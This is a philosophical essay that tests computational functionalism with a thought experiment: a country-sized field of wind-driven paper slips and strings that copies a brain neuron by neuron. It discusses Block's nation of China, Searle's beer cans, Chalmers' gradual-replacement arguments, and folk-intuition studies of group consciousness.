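# Could a network of strings and paper slips in a windy field be conscious? The objections from unity, intrinsic dynamics and observer-relativity

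## The scenario and the theory it tests

Computational functionalism is the theory that anything that carries out the right computation is conscious, whatever it is made of. On this theory, a human brain is conscious because of the computation it performs, so a machine made of silicon, or of wood and wire, would be conscious too if it performed the same computation. Since the 1960s philosophers have tested this idea by imagining machines made of unlikely parts. One is an enormous windy field of paper slips joined by strings, in which each slip does the job of one neuron and each string does the job of one connection between neurons. As the wind blows, slips turn over and strings tighten, and the pattern of turning slips matches the pattern of firing neurons in a particular person's brain. If the theory is true, the field has the experiences that person would have.

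### What the theory claims

"Conscious" can mean awake, attentive or aware of oneself. Here it refers to phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin gives tickles, pains and visual experiences as the obvious examples, and adds that even pondering the fact that ice is made of water has a certain phenomenology. The question is therefore whether the network in the field could feel anything, such as pain, which is separate from whether it could play chess or answer a letter.

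Functionalism is the view that causal roles, not materials, determine which mental states a thing has. On this view, pain is whatever state is typically caused by bodily damage and in turn causes wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop. That description doesn't mention nerve cells, so it leaves room for multiple realisability, which *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) explains as the idea that different physical architectures may realise the same mental state.

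Computational functionalism narrows the relevant role to a computational one, so that implementing the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. The view goes back to Hilary Putnam, and *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his 1967 statement of it. Putnam wrote about pain, proposing that every organism that can feel it is a probabilistic automaton, a device with a list of possible states and a table that gives, for each state and input, the probabilities of what comes next. For him, being able to feel pain is having a table of a certain kind, and an organism with such a table is in pain when and only when some of its sensory inputs fall within a certain set. Putnam added that no organism that can feel pain divides into parts which separately have tables of that kind. This restriction would rule out a creature whose parts were people, but it does not obviously rule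 out the field, since a single slip of paper has no such table.

Later writers use the name more loosely. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines computational functionalism as the view that computational organisation determines consciousness, and warns that people understand the term in different ways. The windy-field scenario challenges only the claim that the right computation is sufficient for a mind. It doesn't challenge the view that a mind needs the right computation *and* something else. Nor does it challenge what *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) describes as weak computationalism, the view that cognitive science has to describe minds in computational terms but minds need not be computational systems.

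*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) lists three claims that one must believe to accept the theory, each of which can be challenged separately: the brain's relevant dynamics are computable in principle, some physically realisable hardware can run the simulation, and the simulation preserves whatever functional organisation mental states depend on. The field scenario assumes the first and sets the second aside by stipulation, since nobody could build the network. The scenario copies a brain neuron by neuron to make the remaining claim as hard to deny as possible.

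David Chalmers has given the best-known argument that organisation is enough for consciousness. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020) quotes his definition of functional organisation as "the abstract pattern of causal interaction between the components of a system", perhaps together with inputs and outputs. His principle of organisational invariance states that two systems with the same fine-grained causal structure have the same mental states, including conscious ones. In support, he imagines replacing someone's neurons with silicon parts, a few at a time, so that each part affects its neighbours just as the old neuron did. If the person's experience changed radically, they could not notice, because everything that leads to noticing and reporting would stay the same. Chalmers thinks it implausible that experience could change so much without anybody being able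 to tell. If he is right, the argument does not depend on the replacement parts being silicon.

Functionalists disagree about how much of a brain's organisation a copy has to share. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, distinguishes two positions. Mainstream functionalists hold that a brain has a mind because of the detailed neuron-level processing throughout it, including everything between the sensory and motor neurons. Input-output functionalists hold that what lies between makes no difference, and that any system whose outputs depend on its inputs as yours do has the same mental states as you.

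Input-output functionalists and mainstream functionalists disagree about Blockhead, a creature that Ned Block introduced in 1981. In Pelczar's version, surgeons remove a person's brain and put the body under the control of a computer that runs a huge workbook of spreadsheets. Each sheet has three columns. The computer looks up the body's current sensory state in the first column, sends out the motor command in the second, then opens the sheet named in the third. Somebody has filled in the cells so that the body behaves, and would behave in any situation, exactly as it did before. An input-output functionalist has to say that Blockhead has a mind. A mainstream functionalist says it doesn't, because looking up rows in a table is nothing like what a brain does. Pelczar takes the input-output side, though he holds only that the laws of nature tie experience to inputs and outputs, not that experience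 consists in them.

General remarks about "functionalism" often blur this difference. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness*, for instance, states that functionalism does not distinguish between a feed-forward network, in which signals run one way, and a recurrent network, which has loops, if the two compute the same function. This is true of input-output functionalism but not of the mainstream view. The field of slips copies the inner organisation of a brain, including its loops. If the slips at its edges also match the brain's inputs and outputs, both kinds of functionalist have to count it as conscious.

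Implementation is the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out. An abstract computation is a set of rules for passing from state to state. Roughly, a physical system implements it when the system's states can be paired with the computation's states so that the physical changes follow the rules. This definition leaves open whether any pairing counts, however contrived, or whether the physical states must cause one another in the right way, including in situations that never arise. The answer determines which fields of paper the theory applies to.

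### Mills, stadiums and beer cans

The windy field belongs to an old family of thought experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* begins its history with Leibniz, who early in the eighteenth century imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it, as in a mill. Leibniz wrote that the visitor would find parts pushing on other parts, but nothing that would explain a perception. In 1961 the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov published "The Game", a story in which a stadium full of people act as the switches and memory cells of a computer and so translate a sentence from Portuguese, a language none of them knows. In 1974 Lawrence Davis imagined duplicating a brain with telephone lines and offices full of staff. In 1978 Block imagined the citizens of China together realising a human mind for an hour, and used the case to argue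 that a system could have the right organisation and no experience.

Retellings of Block's case usually have each person imitate one neuron. In *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, a hundred billion people do this, communicating by radio. In Block's own version, as presented in *The China Brain*, each person handles one line of a machine table, which specifies the next state and output for a given current state and input. Block guesses that a billion people might be enough. The windy-field scenario copies neurons, as the retellings do, because this preserves the brain's causal pattern, whereas a table of states need not.

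In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. One reply he considered was that a program might copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He answered by imagining a man who looks up in a book which valves to open and shut in a set of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the far end, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Later in the paper he adds "a set of wind machines" to the list of things that could run the program.

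The thought experiment most similar to the windy field came two years later, in a review Searle wrote for The New York Review of Books. He imagined a computer made of "millions (or billions) of old beer cans" on levers, powered by windmills. The cans bang into one another in a pattern that exactly matches the neuron firings in a thirsty brain, and at the end a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Searle asked whether anyone supposes that this apparatus is literally thirsty.

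The string-and-slip field is a variant of these cases that differs in two helpful ways. It contains no people, so nobody can confuse whether the system has a mind with what a clerk inside it knows. Its slips also influence one another directly, whereas Searle left open how his machine worked. Its cans could bang in strict correspondence with neural firings because they act on one another as neurons do, or because the machine runs a program line by line and bangs the matching cans as it goes. A mainstream functionalist may care a great deal which of these it is.

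### Building the field

Each slip lies flat on the grass, hinged along one edge and held down by a sprung catch. Strings run to the catch from other slips. Each string is either slack or taut, and every taut string pulls on the catch with the same force. The catch opens when at least *k* strings pull at once. The builder sets *k*, a whole number, by choosing the spring. The wind then lifts the slip and turns it over, which pulls its outgoing strings taut. At the end of the step, a weight brings the slip back down and the catch closes.

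In symbols, let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ stand for the incoming strings, with 1 for taut and 0 for slack. The slip flips on the next step if and only if *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ ≥ *k*. With two incoming strings there are four cases:

| First string | Second string | Taut strings | Slip with *k* = 2 | Slip with *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slack | slack | 0 | stays | stays |
| taut | slack | 1 | stays | flips |
| slack | taut | 1 | stays | flips |
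| taut | taut | 2 | flips | flips |

The slip with *k* = 2 computes AND because it flips only if both strings are taut. The slip with *k* = 1 computes OR. Here taut means "true"; if slack means "true" throughout, the two slips swap functions, which raises a problem discussed later. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed similar threshold units as a model of nerve cells in 1943.

Slips like these could not make up a brain on their own, because an extra taut string can only help a slip flip, whereas many real neurons inhibit others. So some strings must work a bolt that keeps a slip down while the string is taut. With bolts, three slips can compute "one or the other but not both". Slips P and Q each have a string from A and a string from B, with *k* = 1 for P and *k* = 2 for Q. Slip R has an ordinary string from P, with *k* = 1, and a bolt string from Q. If only one of A and B flips, P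 flips and Q doesn't, so R flips a step later. If A and B flip together, P and Q both flip, and Q's string bolts R down. Two slips that pull on each other in turn will keep flipping once started, which gives the field a memory. With enough slips, a builder could make any circuit in a digital computer.

Neurons are more complicated than this. Some connections have more influence than others, so the builder ties the important strings further out along the lever of the catch. Connections also change with experience. The blog post *Classic and connectionist computationalism* (2024) points out that a brain cannot update its synapses all at once, only through neural activity over time. The knots in the field should therefore slide along their levers as the slips pull on them, without anyone moving them by hand. What goes on inside each neuron may matter too. In that case the builder replaces each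 slip with a patch of slips that copies the inner workings of the cell, which makes the field bigger but doesn't change the philosophical question.

The wind powers all of this without steering any of it. Any wind strong enough to lift a slip will produce the same sequence of flips, because the strings settle which catches open. Its role is like that of the mains supply to a computer, or of blood sugar to a neuron. (Whether the likeness is close enough is the subject of one of the three objections.)

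The easiest brain to copy would be that of someone dreaming, because it has little input or output. To copy a waking brain, the builder would have to connect the slips at the edge of the network to a body, perhaps by radio, and slow the body's surroundings down to match the network's speed.

They would have to be slowed down a lot. A human brain is usually estimated to have about 86 billion neurons. *Classic and connectionist computationalism* puts the number of synapses in the hundreds of trillions. That is a loose figure from an informal source, but only the order of magnitude matters here. With 300 trillion strings, each slip would have about 3,500. At one slip per square metre, 86 billion slips would cover 86,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Austria. If one step in the field takes a second and corresponds to a millisecond in the brain, one second of thought takes 1,000 seconds,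 or about 17 minutes, and a night's hour and a half of dreaming takes two months.

Even that is generous, because a square field of this size is some 290 kilometres across, and a tug needs about a minute to travel that far even along steel wire. If every string has to deliver its pull within one step, each step must last about a minute, and a second of thought takes about 17 hours. A visitor who spent an afternoon at this country-sized expanse of paper would notice little happening. None of this counts against the field being conscious, unless consciousness has a minimum speed.

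### Three fields that look alike

The visitor could not tell by looking whether the strings were doing anything. This matters because three quite different set-ups could look the same, and an argument that works against one may fail against another.

The field just described is the *wired field*. Because its strings carry influence from slip to slip, it has a brain's full causal organisation, meaning the pattern of which parts affect which others, including what they would do in other circumstances. For example, when a slip with *k* = 2 flips because both its strings are taut, it would have stayed down if one had been slack. Truths about what would have happened if things had been different are called counterfactuals, and the wired field's counterfactuals match the brain's.

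In the *chance field*, all the strings have been cut and the catches removed. The slips blow about freely, and by chance the wind flips them in exactly the sequence that the wired field would have gone through. If each slip is equally likely to flip or not at each step, independently of the rest, the probability of this happening for a single second of thought (86 billion slips over 1,000 steps) is one in 2 to the power of 86 trillion, a number with about 26 trillion digits. That probability is not zero, so the case is possible, and philosophers ask what to say about it. The field goes through all the right states, but its slips no longer depend on one another as they did in the wired field. A slip that flips just after the two it was once connected to would have flipped whatever they had done. Maudlin devised a machine to raise the same question about states and causes.

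The *mapped field* does not even have the right states. Its slips blow about haphazardly. An observer films them, numbers the successive arrangements of the whole field, and writes a key that matches the first arrangement to the first state of the dreaming brain, the second to the second, and so on. The key works as long as no arrangement has to stand for two different states, and anyone who has it can "read" a dream from the slips. Some accounts of implementation allow this, though it may look like cheating. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) summarises the worry, which again goes back to Putnam, that if implementation is merely a mapping from physical states to computational ones, then every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. Both the mapped field and a bucket of water would then be conscious.

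### The argument against functionalism

The case against the theory runs as follows.

1. If computational functionalism is true, the wired field is conscious.
2. The wired field is not conscious.
3. So computational functionalism is false.

The argument is valid, so a functionalist has to reject a premise. Some reject the second and accept that the field is conscious; Daniel Dennett responded this way to Block's nation of China. The argument also has some force for people who are sure of neither premise. If the theory entails that the field is conscious, nobody can consistently be more confident that the theory is true than that the field is conscious. Someone who gives the field a 5 per cent chance of being conscious can therefore give computational functionalism at most a 5 per cent chance of being true.

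One possible reason to accept the second premise is that paper and string are the wrong material. Searle writes that "Stones, toilet paper, wind, and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff". Pelczar uses the name organicism for the view that only a biological organism can have a mind like a human one, and he ascribes it to Block. Organicism may be true, but asserting it here only restates the disagreement with functionalists, who claim that the material does not matter. The three objections that follow are more interesting because they do not depend on the material. A critic could raise each of them against a field of living cells, if the cells were laid out in the same way and driven by something outside them.

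According to the objection from unity, only something that is one thing in its own right can have experiences, and the field is an aggregate, like a heap of sand. It also does not belong to a natural kind, a grouping that marks a real division in nature. The objection applies most easily to the chance field and the mapped field, where nothing holds the slips together. To support the second premise, though, it must also apply to the wired field, which at least has strings.

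The objection from intrinsic dynamics is that a conscious system must generate and regulate its own activity, while the field does only what the wind makes it do. This is clearly true of the chance field, where gusts determine every flip. In the wired field, the wind supplies the energy and the strings determine the rest, so the objection depends largely on whether a critic means that the energy comes from outside the field or that the flips are determined from outside it.

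Functionalists could answer both of these objections by narrowing their theory. Suppose that unity, or self-driven activity, is necessary for consciousness. If it consists in parts affecting one another in a certain pattern, then it is part of a system's causal organisation, and functionalists can add it to their account of the right computation or the right way of implementing one. The theory would then no longer imply that the field is conscious. To refute functionalism outright, a critic needs a kind of unity or self-driven activity that a brain has but that copying its causal organisation would not reproduce.

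The objection from observer-relativity, unlike the others, attacks the first premise. That premise depends on the claim that the wired field implements the brain's computation, and the objection is that a system implements a computation only relative to someone who interprets it. In the mapped field, for example, all the computing is in the key. If the same is true of the wired field, there is no fact about what it computes, and the theory no longer implies that it is conscious. This removes the counterexample but also undermines functionalism, because the computation in a human brain would then exist only for an observer too. No theory can base a person's pain on that, since a headache hurts whether or not anyone is interpreting the brain. To keep the theory, a functionalist has to find something about the wired field that makes its computation real, unlike the mapped field's, and then has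 to face the second premise after all. Most people accept that premise before hearing any of the objections, because the idea of a field of paper in pain strikes them as absurd.

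## Whether the intuition against it can be trusted

The idea that paper could be in pain could strike everyone as absurd and still be true. People once felt just as sure that the earth stood still. Anyone who uses this intuition against functionalism therefore needs a reason to trust it. Ned Block, whose nation of China thought experiment is the best-known case of this kind, has tried harder than most to give one.

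### Block's doubt

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block first imagines a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs run to a bank of lights inside the head, and a set of buttons connects to the nerves that work the muscles. A crowd of little men lives in the head, with a notice board that displays a card. The letter on the card stands for the current state of the whole system. When the card reads G and input light 17 comes on, a man whose only job is to respond to that combination presses output button 191 and changes the card to M. None of the men needs to know what the body is doing. Together they carry out a machine table that describes you, so the body walks and talks as you would.

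In the nation of China version, which Block thought might be physically possible, citizens replace the little men and satellites replace the notice board. Block argues that a system could share your organisation even if it lasted only an hour. Part of your organisation is how you would react to a week of reading nothing but the *Reader's Digest*, but he holds that such counterfactuals can all be true of a system that exists only for an instant. By the same reasoning, the wired field has its organisation as soon as the builder ties the last knot, even if the wind never blows.

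Block claims only that there is "prima facie doubt" whether such a system has experiences, meaning a doubt that stands until somebody gives a reason to drop it. He turns the doubt into an argument, which he calls the Absent Qualia Argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experiences). With a toothache as the example, it goes like this:

1. Machine functionalism identifies each mental state with a state of a machine table, so the feeling of toothache is some state S.
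2. The nation of China can be in state S.
3. It is doubtful that the nation of China feels anything when it is in state S.
4. So it is doubtful that the feeling of toothache is state S.

The argument is only as strong as the doubt it rests on, and Block admits that an intuition is worth little by itself. He concedes that no physical mechanism seems likely to have experiences, "least of all a brain". A brain is no more obviously the right sort of thing than a crowd of little men. But he says we know that brains can have experiences, because we have brains and have experiences, and we have no such knowledge about nations.

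He also points out that when a person screams and winces, pain is usually the best explanation, but when the nation's artificial body does so, a better explanation is that people designed it to imitate somebody who screams and winces. The same holds for the wired field. Its builder chose the springs and tied the strings to match a particular brain, so if the field sends out a complaint about a headache, that is weak evidence that anything hurts. This removes a reason to think the field is conscious, but it isn't a reason to think the field is not conscious. A copy of your brain in living tissue would also have a designer, and few people would doubt that it could have headaches.

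Block's case rests on the general principle that we should not accept a doctrine if it has an absurd consequence that we have no independent reason to believe, if nobody can explain the absurdity away, and if there was no good reason to believe the doctrine to begin with. Functionalists have tried to explain the absurdity away, and have also argued that organisation is enough for consciousness.

One of Block's own examples makes the intuition seem less reliable. He uses it to show that Putnam's ban on conscious parts fails to exclude the nation of China. He supposes that people much smaller than electrons live in a distant place. They build ships the size of our elementary particles and fly them exactly as those particles would move, so that huge fleets behave like carbon and oxygen. You settle there, unaware of this, and eat the plants and breathe the air. After a few years, most of your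 body consists of these crewed ships. Block thinks you would feel pain just as you did before, and it is hard to disagree.

So a body full of tiny people can be conscious, while a nation of people with radios probably can't. Block's explanation is that the tiny people's ships change only your microphysics. The electrochemistry of your synapses works as it did before, and no technique of psychology or neurophysiology would reveal the change. By contrast, no neurophysiological description is true of a billion people with radios. He suggests that our intuitions partly reflect a reasonable belief that our mental states depend on our having the psychology or neurophysiology we have.

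This explanation gives a mixed result for the windy field. The field has no synapses, so it fails on neurophysiology as badly as the nation of China does. But it copies a brain's processing neuron by neuron, so any psychological theory that describes thinking in terms of what affects what, and is true of you, is also true of the field. Such a theory need not be true of the nation, which follows a machine table, so the field is a harder case for Block's argument than his own example.

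### What people say about companies

Block writes as if most people would share the doubt. Philosophers and psychologists have since tested whether they do, usually by asking people about companies. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian took up Block's example directly in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* (2010). Their abstract on PhilArchive reports evidence that the intuition is "to some extent, culturally specific". People in Hong Kong distinguished less sharply between groups and individuals than Americans did. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, adds that Huebner's team replicated the basic American finding, so the cultures differed in the size of the gap.

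Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz reported that American finding in 2008. They asked people to rate ten sentences about an invented company, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). In five of the sentences Acme had thoughts or plans, and in the other five it had experiences. Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, repeated the experiment with 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They also asked another 22 people about sentences that had nothing to do with minds. The table gives the lowest and highest average score for each kind of sentence.

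| Kind of sentence | Example | Knobe and Prinz | Sytsma and Machery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts and plans | Acme intends to release a new product | 5.2 to 6.6 | 5.6 to 6.5 |
| Experiences | Acme is feeling excruciating pain | 2.1 to 4.7 | 1.6 to 4.0 |
| Things companies do | Acme is suing another company | not asked | 6.2 to 6.7 |
| Things only individuals do | Acme is eating a burrito | not asked | 1.2 to 2.0 |

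Knobe and Prinz took their results to show that ordinary people have a notion of phenomenal consciousness and don't apply it to groups. In their most striking pair of sentences, "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1 and "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored 2.8.

Sytsma and Machery think the burrito explains much of this. A company can't smile, flinch or lie awake, and people may find it odd to say that Acme is in pain simply because Acme can't do the things that people in pain do. If so, the ratings reflect a difference in function and behaviour, as a functionalist would expect. Because no ordinary company is functionally like a person, comparing the two can't show whether people care about anything beyond function. To find that out, an experimenter has to describe two systems that are functionally alike and see whether people still treat them differently.

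The contrast between regretting and feeling regret has not held up well either. Only the sentence with the high score mentioned what the regret was about, so the two sentences differed in more than the word "feeling". Reuter describes an experiment in which Adam Arico varied these two things separately, using sentences about McDonald's and about a man called Donald. Adding "about the court's ruling" made a large difference to how natural a sentence sounded, but adding "feeling" made none. In another study, Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols asked people to replace a company's name with a pronoun. When the sentence ascribed a mental state, whether a thought or a feeling, people tended to choose a plural pronoun, so they may have been talking about the employees rather than the company itself.

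A robot is a closer comparison to the windy field than a company is, because it has no employees. In one of Huebner's studies, according to Scientific American, people read about a robot that acted exactly like a human being. They were willing to say that it believed triangles have three sides, but not that it felt happy when it got what it wanted. Phelan, however, reports in *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!* that people do credit robots with feelings when the description draws attention to what the feelings do. He and Wesley Buckwalter also found that people attributed happiness and anger to a ghost, which isn't made of anything, as readily as to a living man, provided that the ghost's states had the right causes and effects.

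Knobe and Prinz found something similar. They told people about a chair that a sorceress had given a mind, so that it now thought, made requests and complained. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, people gave an average answer of 5.6 out of 7, against 1.8 for Acme. Because people were told that the chair had a mind, the result is weak evidence about how they see ordinary chairs. It does suggest that being made of wood doesn't in itself stop people from attributing feelings to something.

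None of these experiments directly tested the intuition about the field, because none described a system of mindless parts with a brain's inner organisation. They do show that doubt about group consciousness varies with wording and between cultures, and that much of it may come from noticing that groups behave differently from people. If doubt about the field has the same source, it should weaken once somebody understands that the field has all of the brain's causal organisation. Some people's doubt won't weaken at all, and the functionalist needs another explanation for it.

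### Too big and too slow to picture

The usual explanation is that we can't imagine the thing properly. Paul and Patricia Churchland made this reply to Block. As Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports it, they tried to show that a system as complex as a mind would need at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 little men. Block's billion would fall hopelessly short, and nobody has a clear intuition about a number with thirty million digits. (The observable universe contains something like 10 to the power of 80 atoms.)

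The reply works much better against machine tables than against the field. The Churchlands' figure is roughly 2 to the power of 100 million, the number of patterns that 100 million on-off units can form. A table that lists each pattern on its own line needs that many lines. A system that copies the units needs only 100 million parts, because each pattern is a combination of the parts' states. So the field needs only about as many slips as a brain has neurons.

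Nobody can picture 86 billion of anything. Someone who tries to imagine the field will probably picture a few hundred slips in a meadow. Those slips surely feel nothing, but a few hundred neurons in a dish presumably feel nothing either. People can easily mistake their judgment about a few hundred slips for a judgment about the whole field. This is a reason to distrust the intuition that the field isn't conscious, but our imagination can't show that it is conscious either.

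The Churchlands later offered a comparison that deals with speed as well as size. They imagined someone in the nineteenth century who doubts that light consists of electromagnetic waves. He waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and declares the theory refuted. He is in fact making electromagnetic waves, but they are far too weak to notice, and the magnet would have to oscillate hundreds of trillions of times a second for him to see them. In the same way, a slow and clumsy computation might not look like a mind even if functionalism is right. Searle objected that physics explains how moving magnets produce waves and how waves produce light, whereas nobody has explained how manipulating symbols produces experience. He is right that the comparison doesn't support functionalism, but it does show that looking at a slow, weak instance of something is a poor way to test a theory about what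 that thing is.

Slowness might actually prevent a system from being conscious, and not just mislead us about whether it is. Dennett has argued that speed matters to intelligence, because a creature that thinks too slowly cannot deal with the world in time. Block, though a critic of functionalism, rejects the objection that the nation of China would be too slow to have a mind. He imagines meeting beings who look almost inanimate until we film them, speed up the film and see them holding conversations. They can make sense of us only by slowing down their films of us.

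Dennett and Block don't really conflict here, because Dennett's point is about a system's speed relative to its surroundings. The builder has already dealt with that by copying a dreaming brain or slowing the surroundings down. The field is still slow when measured in seconds, but an abstract computation is defined by the order of its steps, not by how long they take. So a computational functionalist can use slowness to explain why the field *seems* mindless, but not to deny that it has a mind. For that, he would have to add a minimum speed to his theory and explain why experience should need one.

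A pen-and-paper version makes the objection more vivid. Douglas Hofstadter's 1981 dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain" describes a book that records Einstein's brain, with a page for each neuron. By following the instructions and updating the numbers, a reader can work out what Einstein would have said. Suppose a clerk does this for the brain that the field copies. If she has to check 300 trillion connections at every step, at one per second, she needs about nine and a half million years to simulate a millisecond of brain activity, and nine and a half billion years to simulate a second. If the person whose brain it is was dreaming of a burn, computational functionalism seems to imply that her arithmetic causes somebody pain. It is hard to say who feels the pain, when they feel it, or whether it continues while she pauses between calculations.

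A common response is that calculating what a brain does doesn't produce a mind, just as calculating what a storm does doesn't make anything wet. Functionalists reply that this depends on whether pain is like wetness or like arithmetic, since simulating an addition is a way of adding. Neither side can settle that by assertion. But the clerk's marks, unlike the parts of the wired field, affect one another only through her. If she loses interest, the mark for one neuron won't change the mark for the next, whereas a taut string pulls on a catch whether or not anyone is interested. A functionalist who holds that the parts of a conscious system must act on one another directly can therefore deny that the pages have a mind, but can't deny the field a mind on the same grounds.

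Another reply is that neurons look no more promising than slips. Leibniz's visitor would be just as puzzled inside an enlarged brain, where he would see salts crossing membranes and no sign of a perception. Block grants this but answers that we know about brains from our own case. Each of us does know that something about his brain is enough for experience, but introspection doesn't reveal whether it is the chemistry or the organisation. Block asks what he should think if X-rays revealed that his own skull contained thousands of trained fleas, each carrying out a bit of the machine table. He answers, correctly, that this wouldn't refute him, because to suppose that he has both fleas and experiences is to suppose the very thing he doubts. The same goes for a skull full of string and paper. Still, these cases show that being sure of our experiences wouldn't tell us whether our skulls contained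 neurons, fleas, or string and paper.

William Lycan, Maudlin and Gary Bartlett are among the philosophers who do not regard the strangeness of a system's materials as a refutation, so they see no intuition here that needs explaining away. Maudlin thinks arguments from strangeness are not worth having, but not out of loyalty to functionalism, since he goes on to attack computational theories in a different way. On this view, if a good theory implied that a field of paper was in pain, we would have learned something surprising about fields of paper. Block could agree, but would ask what makes the theory good.

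### Replacing a brain piece by piece

*The Conscious Mind* (Chalmers 1996) gives the most influential answer, in two arguments about gradually replacing neurons with silicon parts. The first, about "fading qualia", is meant to show that a copy organised as you are would have experiences of some kind.

1. Suppose that a complete silicon copy of your brain has no experience at all.
2. Between you and the copy there is a long series of possible brains, each with one more silicon part than the last, and all with the same causal organisation.
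3. Somewhere along the series experience disappears, either at a single step or gradually.
4. It does not disappear at a single step, because replacing one neuron out of billions would not switch off a whole mind.
5. It does not disappear gradually, because somebody in the middle of the series would then be badly wrong about his own experiences, though he was rational and attentive.
6. So the copy does have experience.

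Natural thresholds, such as the point at which cooling water suddenly freezes, don't refute the fourth step. Freezing changes how the molecules affect one another, but the way the parts affect one another never changes along this series. If a mind suddenly vanished at neuron 40,000,000,001, nothing in how the brain worked would explain why.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Chalmers asks us to imagine Joe, who is halfway along and is looking at something bright red. If his experience is fading, he sees only a tepid pink. Yet his brain has the same organisation as yours, so he says that he sees bright red, and by every test he believes it. He can also reason about colour as well as anyone. People do sometimes make enormous mistakes about their own experience, as when patients with certain brain injuries deny that they are blind, but something has gone wrong with those patients'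 thinking, and nothing has gone wrong with Joe's. Chalmers therefore finds it much more likely that Joe sees bright red.

This leaves open whether the copy's experiences are like yours. It might see blue where you see red and still call it "red". The "dancing qualia" argument is meant to rule that out.

1. Suppose that the silicon copy sees blue when you see red.
2. Divide the series between you and the copy into ten stretches. Across at least one stretch the colour must change enough for a person to notice, or the two ends could not differ so much.
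3. Take the brain at the start of that stretch. Install the silicon parts for the whole stretch beside the neurons they would replace, with a switch that puts either set in charge.
4. Flip the switch while the person is looking at an apple. The colour he experiences changes.
5. The signals reaching the rest of his brain do not change, so he notices nothing, however often the switch goes back and forth.
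6. It is not credible that colours could dance before a person's eyes without his noticing. So the copy sees red when you do.

Chalmers is a dualist who thinks organisation and experience are distinct. He holds that a copy without experience is logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. His principle of organisational invariance is a claim about the laws of nature in our world. He calls this position nonreductive functionalism, and it has the same consequence for the windy field as ordinary functionalism.

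### From a demon to the wind

Many people who accept all this for silicon will resist it for paper. Chalmers extends the series to address them in his reply to Searle's Chinese room. He imagines replacing each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny, fast demon that receives signals from neighbouring demons and passes signals on exactly as the neuron did. Then one demon takes over a neighbour's job as well as its own, and records the extra neuron's state on a slip of paper. The demons keep combining jobs in this way until only one is left, rushing around the skull to read and alter billions of slips.

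If the fading and dancing qualia arguments work for silicon, they work here too, since each arrangement has the same organisation as the one before. The result resembles Searle's room, where a worker who understands nothing handles a great deal of paper. But Chalmers can say that the system of slips has the experiences, because the slips now influence one another in the same pattern as the neurons did. The demon is only the means by which one slip affects another, so it doesn't matter whether he understands Chinese.

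The wind and strings could take over the demon's job. For each slip, he has to find out the states of the slips that feed into it, apply the neuron's rule, change the slip if the rule requires it, and supply the effort. In the wired field, taut strings bring in the states, the spring on the catch implements the rule, and the wind turns the slip and supplies the effort. The builder could therefore replace the demon gradually, fitting strings and a catch to one slip at a time until he has nothing left to do. The organisation stays the same throughout. If anything, it improves, because slips that once affected each other only through the demon now do so directly and simultaneously. A wind that merely happened to turn the right slips could not replace him, because it would not apply any rule.

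The builder can't replace neurons directly with the field's slips, because the slips are too slow. A slip that takes a second to turn would respond to a living neuron about a thousand steps too late, so a brain that was half tissue and half windblown paper wouldn't work, and the series would have no middle stages. She can instead use the demon's slips, which are as small and quick as the story needs, until no living cells remain, and only then enlarge the system and slow it down. This can be gradual too, since about 700 successive slowings of 1 per cent make the system a thousand times slower. Every part slows in proportion, so the order of events and the dependence of each on the others never change, and a dreaming system couldn't tell that it had slowed. Anyone who thinks the field is too slow to be conscious has to say either that experience stops at one of those 700 slowings or that it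 fades while the dreamer goes on dreaming that nothing has changed.

### Would Joe notice?

The argument now depends on whether Joe could be as wrong as the critic says he is. Block and Eric Schwitzgebel object that introspection could not detect the fading, so its failure to do so should not surprise us. Introspection works on signals from the rest of the brain, and every new part sends out the same signals as the neuron it replaced. Joe will therefore judge that he sees bright red whether or not his experience of red has faded. Similarly, if a mechanic replaced the float in a car's petrol tank with a device that always sent the gauge the signal for a full tank, the needle would point to full even if the tank were empty. The reading would not be evidence of petrol, and it would not be surprising that a good gauge was wrong.

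Chalmers can reply that a mind isn't related to its experiences as a gauge is to a tank. It does seem outrageous that a fully rational person could experience a faint pink and sincerely believe it to be bright red. But every rational person we have met had a brain made of neurons. Such people are rarely so wrong about their experiences, and the question at issue is whether the same is true of people with silicon parts.

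The objection also makes it harder for the critic to trust his own belief that he sees red. If Joe would believe that he saw red in either case, then the critic, it seems, would hold his belief even if he had no experiences. Chalmers devotes a chapter, "The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgment", to this difficulty. It is a bigger problem for him than for most, because he thinks that the physical causes of our judgments are complete without experience. A materialist critic is better placed, because he can say that in an ordinary brain the experience is some property of the neurons and helps to cause the belief, whereas in Joe a substitute causes the same belief. Similarly, the petrol gauge in an ordinary car is trustworthy even though somebody could rig it. So the critic can escape scepticism if he accepts that experience depends on a property of neurons that a perfect functional substitute would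 lack.

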